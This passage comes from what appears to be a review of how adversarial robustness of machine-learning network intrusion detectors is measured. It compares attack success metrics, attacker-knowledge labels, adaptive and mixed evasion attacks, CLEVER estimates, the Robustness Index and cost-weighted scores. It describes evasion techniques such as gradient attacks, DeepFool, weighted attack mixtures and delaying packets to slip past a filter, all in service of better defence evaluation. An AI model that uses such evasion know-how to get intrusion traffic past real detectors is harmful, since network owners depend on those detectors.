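An attacker with a copy of the model can compute as many gradients as necessary without anyone noticing, so AttackBench's limit on computation does not measure the attacker's risk of being noticed.

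An attack that works in theory can also take too long to carry out. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* notes that its attacks query a model up to 50 times, which is too slow for the traffic inside a vehicle. The study therefore tested whether an attacker could prepare a sequence of packets in advance and send it later, when the preceding traffic looked similar. This worked well for only two of the twelve message types, both of which have values that change slowly. One prepared sequence had nearly 1,800 possible moments for reuse, and success rates reached 95% when an average of 38 preceding packets matched. For the other ten types, suitable moments were rare, so an intruder might have to wait a long time for one. The 95% success rate does not account for this wait.

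### What the attacker knows

Papers usually label the attacker's knowledge with terms such as "grey-box", but they define these terms differently. In the automotive study, a grey-box attacker has the detector's training data but does not know its design. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* gives the example of a grey-box attacker who knows the design but lacks the training data. In CARE, a grey-box attacker knows how the detector computes its features and can query it. A short description of the attacker is clearer than a label. For example, *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* describes its own attacker as an outsider who has no access to the detector, builds a similar network from public information, records that network's traffic and trains a substitute model on the recordings.

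The automotive study shows how much knowledge can change a result. To record the size of the changes, it introduces a measure called aggregate perturbation (AP):

AP = (1/N) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̃ᵢ‖∞

Here xᵢ is an original malicious packet, x̃ᵢ is the altered version, and N is the number of malicious packets. AP is the largest change to any field in a packet, averaged over all malicious packets. All fields run from 0 to 1, so AP does too. AP measures the changes an attack actually made, whereas ε is a limit set on the attack.

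The study used three attacks. Two are versions of the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats small gradient steps. The third, DeepFool, estimates where the detector's decision boundary is and tries to step just across it. Averaged over all experiments, the results were:

| Attack | Attacker's knowledge | AP | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, shrinking steps | Full | 0.02 | −7.8 points |
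| BIM, shrinking steps | Training data only | 0.02 | −0.8 points |
| BIM, shrinking steps | Similar data only | 0.01 | −2.0 points |
| BIM, straight-line steps | Full | 0.08 | −20.1 points |
| BIM, straight-line steps | Training data only | 0.08 | −5.7 points |
| BIM, straight-line steps | Similar data only | 0.05 | −5.2 points |
| DeepFool | Full | 0.17 | −30.9 points |
| DeepFool | Training data only | 0.17 | −10.4 points |
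| DeepFool | Similar data only | 0.15 | −10.4 points |

The first two rows for each attack have the same AP because the study tested the same altered packets on the model used to create them and on the other detectors. With DeepFool, packets of identical size reduced recall by 31 points when the attacker had the exact model and by 10 points otherwise. Attackers gained little or no advantage from having the detector's own training data instead of similar data from elsewhere.

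AP is useful alongside a success rate, but as an average it can hide how an attack spreads its changes. AP is 0.05 whether an attack changes every packet by 0.05 or changes one packet in ten by 0.5 and leaves the rest alone. A large AP also does not guarantee success. In one experiment with false engine-speed messages, straight-line BIM changed the packets by 0.68 on average, and the simplest detector still caught all of them. DeepFool's changes were so small that the AP rounds to 0.00, yet recall fell from 100% to 15%. Testing with BIM alone would have suggested that the detector could withstand large changes.

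### Attacks adapted to the defence

A test of a defence should also include adaptive attacks, which are designed with that defence in mind. Suppose the owner of the example detector adds a filter that flags padded packets, and the filter catches 300 of the 360 flows that had evaded detection. The ASR falls from 40% to 60/900 = 6.7%. An attacker who learns about the filter might delay packets instead of padding them and get 270 flows past both the detector and the filter, for an ASR of 30%. The 6.7% is correct for attackers who don't know about the filter, but the 30% is a better guide to how much protection the filter adds.

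CARE's adaptive attack adds together the changes δ₁, δ₂ and so on that several existing attacks propose:

δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …

A search procedure tries different weights for the attacks being combined, using earlier results to choose the next weights. Against detectors that combine several models, the resulting mixed attack had success rates above 50% and did about 15% better than giving each attack equal weight. In one test on network traffic, the search found its best mixture on the 19th trial. This mixture combined two attacks in a 7:3 ratio and succeeded 99.5% of the time. If the attacker has to measure each trial's success on the real detector, the query count should include those trials.

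Zhang, Liu and Dong also tested adversarial training, in which the detector learns from altered examples. Training on one attack stopped more than 95% of that attack's examples but gave weak protection against others. They therefore propose training on several attacks, weighted so that the detector resists all of them. They expect this detector to resist mixtures of attacks too, but it may not, because two changes that fail separately may succeed in combination. Their adaptive attacker is also fairly limited, because it can change the mixture but can't invent a method that was not part of the training, as a real intruder could.

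### Estimating the distance to an error

Any attack may miss a change that would fool the detector, so researchers would like to measure robustness without relying on one. CLEVER, short for Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness, estimates the smallest change that would cause a wrong classification. Let g be the margin by which the correct class outscores its closest rival, and let L be the fastest rate at which this margin can change near the input. Then no change smaller than g/L can alter the classification. For example, if g is 0.6 and L is 3, this limit is 0.2.

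L is hard to find, so CLEVER estimates it from the largest gradients it samples around the input. If the samples miss a point where the rate is 6, the formula guarantees safety only up to a distance of 0.1, which is half the CLEVER score.

The categorical study reports CLEVER scores below 1.5 for ping sweeps, operating-system scans and vulnerability scans, all forms of reconnaissance, and above 8.0 for brute-force password guessing. It concludes that reconnaissance traffic is vulnerable whatever the model. However, the formula it gives is different from CLEVER:

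score = [1 / (N(N − 1))] · Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖₂, summed over all pairs i ≠ j

This is the average distance between N = 100 flows of the same class. The formula does not involve a classifier, so the score is the same for all three models, although their accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.01 ranged from 27% to 95.5%.

The spread of a class is also a poor guide to how far its flows are from being misclassified. Suppose a detector looks at a single feature and raises an alert whenever its value is below 0.9. If all scans have values between 0.10 and 0.12, the average distance between them is at most 0.02, but each would have to move by at least 0.78 to evade detection. A widely scattered class could have many flows close to the threshold. The study adds a "perturbability" score, but this is practically the same average taken over all test flows in the class, so it is not an independent check.

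The contrast between the two kinds of traffic may still be real, because it also appears in the study's attacks on the models. F1 fell by up to 78% for reconnaissance but by only 0.04% for brute-force traffic under similar conditions. These drops are evidence about these models and attacks, while the scores of 1.5 and 8.0 show only that the brute-force flows in this dataset vary more than the reconnaissance flows.

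Even a correctly calculated CLEVER score cannot certify a detector, because certification requires a proof, and the study says that its estimates are not guarantees. One method it suggests for future work, interval bound propagation, calculates the range of outputs that a range of inputs could produce. Suppose this method proves that no change below 0.02 can make a given flow evade the detector, and an attack succeeds with a change of 0.05. The smallest successful change must then be between 0.02 and 0.05, so a CLEVER score of 0.08 for that flow would be wrong.

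## How far published results can be compared

Dyrmishi and colleagues provide the best count of what researchers measure. Their review covers 53 studies that each proposed a new attack on models for tabular data, meaning rows of numbers and categories such as flow records. Nineteen of the studies concern cybersecurity, including intrusion detection, phishing and spam. Dyrmishi and colleagues recorded which of eight practical matters each study built into its attack or its tests:

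| Matter considered | Studies, out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Efficacy: how often the attack fools the model | 53 |
| Feasibility: whether the altered data obeys the rules of the domain | 44 |
| Suitability of the datasets | 30 |
| Defences | 19 |
| Efficiency: time, queries or other costs | 18 |
| Transfer to other models | 15 |
| Plausibility: whether the altered data looks realistic | 11 |
| Preserved meaning: whether the original label is still correct | 6 |

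The last row matters most for intrusion detection, since it concerns whether an altered attack is still an attack. Only six studies considered it.

Some of the higher counts rest on loose criteria. A study could qualify under feasibility just by keeping each feature within its normal range. Only 28 studies enforced relationships between features, the kind of rule that most evasions based on packet and byte volumes broke in tests by Espindola and colleagues. Only 13 of these studies also enforced valid ranges and a list of features that the attacker cannot change.

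The 53 studies that measured efficacy used different metrics. Most reported an attack success rate (ASR) or accuracy under attack, but six used the evasion increase rate (EIR), which is the relative fall in recall, and three used a mean probability of success. Measures of efficiency varied more. Some studies gave the average running time, and others gave the time per iteration, the number of queries or the ratio of success to time, but seconds on one computer can't be converted into queries to a detector.

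The review has limits as evidence about intrusion detection. It left out papers that tested models with existing attacks, and it left out attacks that operate before feature extraction, so studies that edit packets are missing. The counts describe how inventors of feature-space attacks test their inventions. Other researchers would also struggle to repeat many of those tests, because only 21 of the 61 attacks have public code, according to the review's tables. (Its discussion section reverses this and gives 21 as the number without code.)

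Several authors say that the field lacks a standard. Alatwi's (2024) doctoral thesis at Newcastle University, *Evaluation and Detection of Adversarial Attacks in ML-based NIDS*, lists the lack of standardised metrics as one obstacle to comparing detectors. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* finds no earlier work that compared neural networks and tree-based models with one consistent method. Espindola, Santin and Casimiro (2026) identify six open challenges in their survey *Understanding the Adversary* and offer a roadmap toward detectors with a firmer empirical basis.

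These statements are weaker evidence than the counts. Anyone who introduces a new measure has a reason to stress that the old ones are inadequate, and Alatwi introduces one. She also co-wrote the 2021 review with Morisset and published the 2026 comparison of fifteen models, under the spelling Alatawi, so her statements are not independent of those two sources.

### Clashing names

Papers can use the same name for different calculations, so comparing results by name alone can mislead. *TAD* (Debicha, Bauwens and colleagues, 2022) defines an attack's success rate as the difference between the model's performance before and after the attack, which most other papers would call a drop. The definition does not specify a performance measure, and the paper uses precision, recall and F1. For the 10,000-flow example, the "success rate" could therefore be 5.0, 35.0 or 23.4 points, depending on the measure.

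The abbreviation PDR has two meanings. For Basuki and Kurniasih, it is the Performance Drop Rate, a relative fall in F1. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, use it for the malicious Probability Decline Rate:

PDR = 1 − average of (score after the attack / score before the attack)

This measures how far the detector's suspicion falls, whether or not the traffic evades detection.

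False positive rates are sometimes not comparable even within one paper. In *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that sort flows into ten classes. For some detectors they averaged the false positive rates of the ten classes, while for their own they pooled the errors of all classes. They warn that the two measures are not interchangeable.

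The next table applies these definitions to the 10,000-flow example. The last row uses the clean test with its two classes.

| Name | One calculation | Another calculation | Values in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Performance before minus performance after (Debicha and colleagues) | Share of altered attacks classified as normal (Alatawi) | 35 points of recall; 45% |
| PDR | Average relative fall in score (Han and colleagues) | Relative fall in F1 (Basuki and Kurniasih) | Unknown without the scores; 25.8% |
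| EIR | 1 − (detection rate after / before) (Lin and colleagues) | Detection rate after / before (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | 38.9%; 61.1% |
| False positive rate | Average of the rates for each class (Apurba and colleagues) | Errors of all classes pooled (the same paper) | 5.5%; 1.9% |

The third row is probably a misprint in the review, which omits the "1 −" from the formula. The mistake would still reverse a ranking. For the support vector machine that Lin and colleagues attacked with disguised denial-of-service records, the original formula gives 99.95% and the printed one gives 0.05%.

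The false positive rates can differ far more than in the example. One model that Apurba and colleagues tested labelled every flow benign, so it never raised a false alarm, but its published false positive rate is 10%. Every attack counts as a false positive for the benign class, so that class has a rate of 100%, the other nine have rates of zero, and the average is 10%. Pooling the classes would have given about 0.3%, because attacks made up about 2.5% of the dataset.

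The opposite problem is one calculation with several names. Han and colleagues changed the timing of malicious packets and inserted extra packets among them. They then calculated two evasion rates:

MER = 1 − (original malicious packets detected after / detected before)

DER = 1 − (original and inserted packets detected after / original packets detected before)

MER stands for original Malicious traffic Evasion Rate, and DER for Detection Evasion Rate. Both have the same form as the EIR, but only MER always equals it, because DER also counts alerts on the inserted packets. If the attacker in the 10,000-flow example sent 100 extra flows and 30 of them triggered alerts, MER would still be 38.9%, while DER would be 1 − 580/900 = 35.6%. MER differs from the conditional ASR, which is 40% here, because it also subtracts flows that the attack newly exposed. However, the paper describes MER as the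 share of originally detectable traffic that goes undetected, which sounds like the conditional ASR.

Even the label "grey-box" has two more meanings in these papers. Han and colleagues' grey-box attacker knows which features the detector uses but nothing about its classifier. In *TAD*, the grey-box attacker knows everything about the detector except its defences.

### Converting one measure into another

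Papers' use of different measures would matter less if readers could convert one measure into another. Dividing an accuracy drop by the prevalence gives the fall in recall, but only if the attack leaves the number of false alarms unchanged. If the false alarm rate in the 10,000-flow example had risen by one percentage point during the attack, 90 of the 350 extra errors would have been false alarms, and recall would have fallen by only 26 points. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* assumes that false alarms stay constant, but few papers state this assumption. Readers can also convert a fall in F1 if the paper gives the numbers of malicious flows and false alarms. With 1,000 malicious flows and 90 false alarms, an F1 of 0.671 means 550 detections.

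The conditional ASR needs more information, namely the recall r before the attack and the share d of malicious flows that the detector newly catches:

conditional ASR = (recall drop + d) / r

Papers rarely report d, but a reader can bound it, because the detector cannot newly catch more flows than it missed before, or more than it catches in total under attack. In the example, d is at most 10%, so the conditional ASR is between 35/90 = 38.9% and 45/90 = 50%. The range narrows as the original recall rises, and is about one percentage point wide at a recall of 99%.

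Two published results show this conversion at work. Lin and colleagues disguised denial-of-service records and tested them on a neural network, among other detectors. Han and colleagues disguised a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which comes from many machines at once, and tested it on Kitsune. Kitsune is a NIDS that learns to reproduce normal traffic and treats a large reproduction error as suspicious. One paper gives an EIR and the other an MER, and both give the original recall:

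| | Lin and colleagues, neural network | Han and colleagues, Kitsune |
|---|---|---|
| Recall before the attack | 82.7% | 97% |
| Measure in the paper | EIR 98.1% | MER 55.9% |
| Recall under attack | 1.6% | 42.7% |
| Fall in recall | 81.1 points | 54.3 points |
| Unconditional ASR | 98.4% | 57.3% |
| Conditional ASR | 98.1% to 100% | 55.9% to 59.0% |

The figures for Kitsune under attack can be calculated from its original recall: 0.97 × (1 − 0.559) = 42.7%. Either paper could have used any of these measures without running another experiment.

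The Probability Decline Rate cannot be converted in this way. Han and colleagues repeated their attack on Kitsune with attackers who knew none, half, three quarters or all of the detector's features:

| Features known | DDoS, MER | DDoS, PDR | Port scan, MER | Port scan, PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 99.99% | 35.6% | 26.3% |
| Half | 41.2% | 99.99% | 72.7% | 49.8% |
| Three quarters | 50.5% | 99.99% | 76.8% | 52.4% |
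| All | 55.9% | 99.99% | 97.7% | 54.6% |

For the DDoS attack, four different evasion rates correspond to the same PDR of 99.99%. In the last row, the attack with the much higher PDR evades detection far less often than the other.

Han and colleagues explain that the DDoS traffic originally had scores many orders of magnitude above those of the other attacks. If the alert threshold is 1, a packet whose score falls from 100,000 to 5 still triggers an alert despite a 99.995% decline, while a packet whose score falls from 1.5 to 0.7 gets through with a decline of only 53%. To convert a PDR, which measures this decline, into an evasion rate, a reader would need the threshold and the score of every packet.

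Han and colleagues prefer PDR to MER because MER depends on the threshold. A measure without a threshold helps show whether an attack is making progress, but an intruder still has to get below the threshold to evade detection. Han and colleagues also leave PDR out of comparisons between different classifiers because it is inconsistent across kinds of model.

### Differences in data and features

The converted figures for the neural network and Kitsune are in the same units, but they do not establish that Kitsune is more robust. Lin and colleagues edited the features of records from NSL-KDD and trained their attack on the detector's outputs. Han and colleagues edited packets from CIC-IDS2017, had no access to the detector's outputs and limited how much the attacker could slow the traffic. The gap of about 41 points in recall under attack could come from any of these differences or from the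 detectors themselves.

Changing only the test set can greatly change a model's score. Apurba and colleagues trained XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees, and tested it without any attack on two sets of flows. On 708,049 flows with the natural mix of traffic, its macro-F1, the average F1 over the ten classes, was 0.475. On 499 flows with the classes balanced, the same trained model scored 0.678. If a study took its clean score from the first set and its score under attack from the second, the score could rise even though the attack had succeeded.

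The share of malicious packets also varies within studies. It ranges from 26% to 99.7% across Han and colleagues' six test sets, so the same fall in recall could lower accuracy almost four times as much on one set as on another.

The choice of features can reverse a ranking. Han and colleagues attacked the same botnet traffic with two feature extractors in turn. AfterImage computes running statistics for each packet, while CICFlowMeter summarises whole connections:

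| Classifier | MER with AfterImage | MER with CICFlowMeter |
|---|---|---|
| KitNET, the classifier in Kitsune | 99.4% | 38.9% |
| Support vector machine | 40.3% | 84.6% |

Of the six classifiers Han and colleagues tested, KitNET is the easiest to evade with the AfterImage feature extractor, and the support vector machine is the easiest with CICFlowMeter. They conclude from the botnet results that traditional methods are more robust than deep neural networks. The AfterImage results mostly fit this conclusion, but with CICFlowMeter the support vector machine does far worse than either neural network. A paper that used only one extractor would have found a clear winner, with no sign that the result depended on the features.

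Authors sometimes compare scores across datasets. Basuki and Kurniasih warn that their macro-F1 on CICIDS2017 is not directly comparable with another team's result on a 2018 dataset. Yet in the same discussion they compare their score of 86.5% with about 79.9% from a study on the much older KDD Cup data, and say the difference is consistent with an advantage of their model's design. Their warning applies at least as strongly to this second comparison. They also merged the fifteen original labels of CICIDS2017 into eight classes, which can raise a score by itself because confusing two kinds of attack that share a label no longer counts as an error.

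### The effect of test procedures

A study of provenance-based detectors, a neighbouring field, gives an idea of how much the test procedure matters. These detectors work on records from a single computer, such as which program started another and which files it opened. In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) note that published results for these systems are hard to compare because papers use different benchmarks, labels, data splits, thresholds and measures. They retested three published systems and their own system, Theseus, under common rules.

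Guerra and colleagues tested every system on finding the same malicious processes (running programs) in a final period not used for training or tuning. They set each system's threshold at the highest score it had given any benign process in separate validation data, and trained every system five times with different random seeds. In one published system, they also switched off a step that grouped the test scores before deciding which were suspicious, because a detector in use has no access to future scores.

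For comparison, they added a very simple rule that flags any program whose name or location did not appear in the training data. This rule had the highest F1 on all four main datasets:

| Dataset | F1, simple rule | Highest F1 of the trained systems |
|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| FiveDirections | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| Trace | 0.107 | 0.008 |
| Theia | 0.273 | 0.251 |

Most of these scores are so low that having the highest one means little. But the trained systems can score very well on other measures. On Cadets, one of them, Velox, had a precision of 88% and an F1 of 0.007, so most of its alerts were correct but it found well under 1% of the malicious processes. It also scored 0.87 on a measure that gives credit for raising at least one correct alert per attack. Velox might be a reasonable choice for an analyst who only needs a first warning, but it would be almost useless for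 tracing the whole intrusion.

The threshold rule affected the result too. On Theia, lowering the threshold for Theseus to 60% of its original value raised its F1 from 0.251 to 0.623, more than twice the simple rule's score. Guerra and colleagues chose that threshold by trying several on the test data, so 0.623 is not a fair estimate of future performance. Still, the simple rule's better result on Theia depended on Theseus using the original, higher threshold.

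None of these tests involved adversarial changes, and the effects may be smaller or larger for network traffic. The simple rule would also be a poor choice against an adaptive intruder, who, as Guerra and colleagues point out, can evade it by using programs already on the computer.

### Conflicting results on ensembles

Researchers disagree about whether ensembles, which combine the answers of several models, resist evasion better than single models. Alatawi describes two studies with conflicting results. Rigaki and Garcia tested decision trees, support vector machines, random forests and a voting ensemble against the FGSM and JSMA attacks, and found that ensembles did not necessarily do better. In another paper, Debicha and others used FGSM and PGD on a partly different set of models and found that ensembles were more robust.

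Alatawi suggests that the result depends on which models are in the ensemble, how diverse they are, which attacks the researchers use and how they run the test. Her own experiments support the point about attacks, since her ensembles of ordinary models let through 98% of PGD samples but only 9% of samples from one version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Both figures are attack success rates from the same study and dataset, so a difference in measures cannot explain the gap.

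The type of attack does not explain the whole difference between the results, though. PGD was one of the two attacks used in the study that favoured ensembles, yet it almost always defeated Alatawi's ensembles. The reason may be which models made up the ensembles, or which model the attackers used to build their samples. The results may also depend on how a study classifies random forests, which are already ensembles of decision trees. If a study counts them as single models, it compares its voting ensembles with stronger single models.

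Findings on adversarial training also conflict. Alatawi cites three studies in which training on altered examples improved robustness, and one by Piplai and others in which it did little to protect models based on generative adversarial networks from FGSM attacks.

### What a shared measure would fix

If every paper reported recall before and under attack, most of the clashing names would cause no harm, and readers could skip the conversions. This would help most where several teams run the same attack on the same data, which seems to be uncommon. The 53 studies reviewed by Dyrmishi and colleagues used 61 datasets, of which 32 (34 in the review's own summary) appeared in only one study and only five appeared in more than four. So for about half the datasets, readers would have no second study to compare with, even if every paper used the same measure.

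A common name for a metric would do little to make results comparable without a common definition. "Attack success rate" is the most familiar term in the field, but papers use different denominators to calculate it and define success differently.

A shared measure would at least give the size of the effects reported for ensembles, in place of descriptions such as "more robust" and "not necessarily better". Finding out why the studies disagree would still require running the same ensembles against the same attacks on the same traffic.

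## Single scores that combine several measures

Someone choosing a detector may find that one has the best recall, another the lowest attack success rate (ASR) and a third the fewest false alarms. A single score that combined these measures would decide between them. Gu, Fogla and colleagues, in *Measuring Intrusion Detection Capability*, complain that it is difficult to tune or evaluate a detector without one. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2005), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared several candidates, including expected cost. Some newer scores also include the ASR.

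### The Robustness Index

Alatawi combines three measures:

RI = (BA + F1 − ASR + 1) / 3

BA is balanced accuracy and F1 is macro-F1, both calculated on a test set that contains altered attacks as well as ordinary traffic. The index runs from 0 to 1. It equals the plain average of BA, F1 and 1 − ASR. Her results were:

| Detectors | BA | Macro-F1 | ASR | RI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended models, average | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
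| Ensembles of ordinary models, average | 0.87 | 0.91 (derived) | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Adversarially trained models, average | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Proposed defence, an adversarially trained ensemble | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.98 |

The ensembles of ordinary models score 0.06 higher than the undefended models, although altered attacks evade both groups equally often. Much of the gain probably comes from the choice of members. Alatawi built the ensembles from nine of the models that did best on clean data, and those nine averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on their own.

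Very different detectors can have the same index. If one has a BA and F1 of 0.9 and an ASR of 0.3, and another has 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, both score 2.5 / 3 = 0.83. With the mix of traffic in Alatawi's test, those scores would fit roughly these two detectors:

| | Detector X | Detector Y |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered attacks caught | 98% | 56% |
| Altered attacks caught | 70% | 90% |
| Normal flows flagged | 5% | 12% |
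| RI | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Y catches more attacks overall only if intruders disguise more than about two thirds of their malicious flows, and it always raises more than twice as many false alarms.

Alatawi describes the index as an equal-weight combination. The three terms do have equal weights, but the errors behind them don't, because a successful evasion raises the ASR and also lowers both BA and F1. In the 10,000-flow example, the index under attack is

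(0.770 + 0.821 − 0.45 + 1) / 3 = 0.714

If another 100 altered flows evade detection, the index falls by 0.065. The ASR accounts for 0.033 of this, BA for 0.017 and F1 for 0.015. Another 100 false alarms would lower the index by only 0.009, so a missed attack lowers it about seven times as much as a false alarm. On a test set with equal numbers of benign and malicious flows and the same error rates, the ratio would be about two. Missed attacks may deserve a heavier penalty, but nobody chose the size of this one, which depends on the traffic mix.

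### Flagging everything or nothing

Detectors that ignore their input are a useful test of any score. At a prevalence of 10%, a detector that flags every flow has a BA of 0.5, a macro-F1 of 0.09 and an ASR of 0. (Its F1 is 0.18 for attacks and 0 for normal traffic.) The index is therefore 1.59 / 3 = 0.53. The other prevalence in this table, 29.6%, is the share of malicious records in Alatawi's test with altered attacks:

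| Detector | RI at 10% prevalence | RI at 29.6% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Flags every flow | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Flags no flow | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The detector that flags everything gets more than half the maximum score and beats two of Alatawi's real models. Using the ASRs implied by their recall, linear discriminant analysis scores about 0.54 and quadratic discriminant analysis about 0.37. Linear discriminant analysis is a weak detector, but it catches 43% of unaltered attacks while flagging only about 5% of normal traffic, so its alerts are some evidence of an attack.

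These results also change how the other scores look. The undefended models' average of 0.68 is only 0.10 above that of a permanent alarm.

### Two classes or three

The undefended models labelled each record as normal or attack. Alatawi gave the adversarially trained models and the proposed defence a third label for altered attacks. If one of these detectors labels an altered attack as an ordinary attack, BA and F1 count this as an error, even though it triggers an alert.

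A detector might flag every malicious record and no normal ones, but label all the altered attacks as ordinary attacks. With two classes, its index would be 1. With three classes and Alatawi's record counts, its BA would be 0.67, its macro-F1 0.56 and its index 0.74, although an analyst would receive the same alerts in both cases.

The third class can also raise the index slightly, because normal traffic then makes up a third of BA instead of half. A detector that labelled all malicious records correctly but labelled 20% of normal ones as ordinary attacks would score 0.92 with two classes and 0.93 with three.

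The 0.68 for undefended models and the 0.80 for adversarially trained ones are therefore on different scales. Based on Alatawi's figures, if the adversarially trained models had only two classes, their average BA would be between about 0.80 and 0.94, compared with 0.79 for the undefended models. For the proposed defence, it would be at least about 0.97. The defence therefore does lead in this test, but the gaps between the index values do not reliably measure improvement. Alatawi also trained the defence on samples from the same eight attacks she used to test it, and she limits her claims to those attacks.

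Alatawi writes that the index is "not to replace the individual metrics" but to help compare models when more than one metric matters, and she reports it alongside its components. This answers much of the criticism, because a reader with the components can see how X and Y differ. This defence is weaker for the individual undefended models, because her main results table omits their ASRs. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* instead assesses robustness with a profile of six components, including clean performance and results under attack.

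### One detector with four scores

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, present a similar score for AURORA, the tool that reduces an attack's success rate when its samples are unrealistic:

score = 100 − (adjusted ASR + adjusted misclassification rate + relative accuracy drop) / 3

All three terms are percentages. The misclassification rate is the share of predictions that change under attack. AURORA adjusts this rate and the ASR for realism, but leaves the accuracy drop as it is.

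Silva and colleagues tested one intrusion detector on 1,000 flows. They used some attacks that respect the rules of the data and some in their original form, which ignore them. They also calculated the score in two ways, by averaging over the attacks and by taking the most effective attack for each term:

| Attacks | Average over attacks | Most effective attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Respect the rules of the data | 65, "robust" | 13, "not robust" |
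| Original form | 83, "very robust" | 73, "robust" |

The score of 65 includes ZOO, an attack that produced no adversarial examples. Without ZOO, the score would drop to roughly 53, which is rated "moderately robust" on AURORA's scale.

The scores in the bottom row are misleadingly high because they credit the detector with resisting attacks that nobody could carry out. Two of the attacks in their original form had a targeted success rate of 100%, but AURORA reduced this to 0.14% because their samples were so unrealistic. Silva and colleagues acknowledge the problem and present the score of 83 as an example of how a user could misjudge a model by testing it with unsuitable attacks.

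The score also contains less information than three independent measures would. The detector's clean accuracy was 99.3%, so nearly every changed prediction was a new error. The unadjusted misclassification rate and the accuracy drop differed by at most one percentage point for every attack.

### Attack success rate under detection

Some systems add a second detector that looks for signs of tampering. An attacker then has to get past both. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) argues that an attack on such a system succeeds only if it changes the prediction and also evades detection. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, measure this for image classifiers with the attack success rate under detection (ASRD):

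ASRD = ASR × miss rate of the tampering detector

The ASRD can distinguish between attacks that have the same ASR. On a standard set of small images, DeepFool and AutoAttack (a bundle of four attacks) both fooled the classifier every time. One simple tampering detector missed 55% of DeepFool's images but only 7% of AutoAttack's, so their ASRDs were 55% and 7%.

The product is exact if the miss rate covers only altered inputs that fooled the classifier. If it covers all altered inputs, the formula assumes that fooling the classifier and escaping the tampering detector are independent events. Take the 900 flows that the example detector first caught, of which 360 evade it after alteration. Suppose a tampering detector misses 225 of the 900, or 25%. The formula gives 0.4 × 0.25 = 10%, or 90 flows, but the true figure depends on which flows the tampering detector misses:

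| The 225 flows that the tampering detector misses | Flows that get past both | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| All evaded the main detector | 225 | 25% |
| 40% evaded the main detector, as the formula assumes | 90 | 10% |
| None evaded the main detector | 0 | 0% |

The formula's result could plausibly be too high or too low. Slight changes are hard to notice but seldom fool the main detector, which would make the result too high. A flow that closely imitates normal traffic may get past both detectors, which would make the result too low.

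The assumption could hardly affect the results of Lorenz and colleagues, because their ASRs were between 95% and 100%. When nearly every altered image fools the classifier, the miss rate over all altered images is almost the same as the miss rate over the successful ones. An earlier paper with the same formula, *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021), calls the ASR "only a scaling factor". That is reasonable at such high rates, but evaluating an intrusion detector with an ASR of 40% requires a joint count.

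Other studies of image classifiers do count the two events together. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) reports the share of attacks that both succeed and go undetected. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) does the same and also gives evidence that the two events can be related. Its tampering detector combines two tests. On 1,000 successful attacks, the change that would fool the classifier further and the change that would hide the image from one of the tests pointed in opposite directions 99.8% of the time. For the other test, they did so only 40.7% of the time. Whether it is reasonable to assume independence may therefore depend on the tampering detector.

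The ASRD also leaves out false alarms. If the tampering detector flags 5% of normal flows, independently of the main detector's 1%, the two together flag 5.95%. False alarms in the 10,000-flow example would rise from 90 to about 535. The capsule study accounts for false alarms by plotting its undetected rate against the false alarm rate.

### Weighting errors by their cost

The Robustness Index contains a hidden exchange rate between missed attacks and false alarms. A cost-weighted score states it openly. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, give the expected cost per session of acting on a detector's alerts as

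EC = (1 − p)·α + C·p·β

Here p is the probability that a session is an intrusion, α is the false alarm rate and β is the share of intrusions missed. C is the cost of a missed intrusion divided by the cost of responding to a false alarm, so the unit of the result is the cost of responding to one false alarm.

Suppose the owner of the example detector could make it more sensitive, and that one flow in 1,000 on the real network is malicious. To keep the example simple, assume that the attacker alters all of the malicious flows:

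| | Current setting | More sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Altered attacks missed | 45% | 30% |
| False alarm rate | 1% | 5% |
| RI on the 10,000-flow test set | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Cost per 1,000 flows if C = 100 | 55 | 80 |
| Cost per 1,000 flows if C = 1,000 | 460 | 350 |

The index ranks the more sensitive setting higher regardless of how much missed attacks and false alarms cost. That setting has the lower expected cost only if a missed attack costs more than about 266 times as much as a false alarm.

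Minimizing expected cost can even mean treating every session as an intrusion. For one detector and a C of 500, Ulvila and Gaffney calculate that this is the best choice once more than about 0.7% of sessions are intrusions. In their example of a simulated air force network, 43 of 660,000 sessions were intrusions, and acting only on alerts was best.

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) argues that expected cost is better than balanced accuracy, F-scores and the Matthews correlation coefficient, partly because it can be adapted to any application. But it requires cost figures, which a researcher testing a detector on public data doesn't have. Ulvila and Gaffney say the organisation that uses the detector should supply them. They note that companies rarely share such figures and that industry surveys can't replace an organisation's own analysis. The organisation would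 also have to estimate how often it faces attacks and how many of them are disguised.

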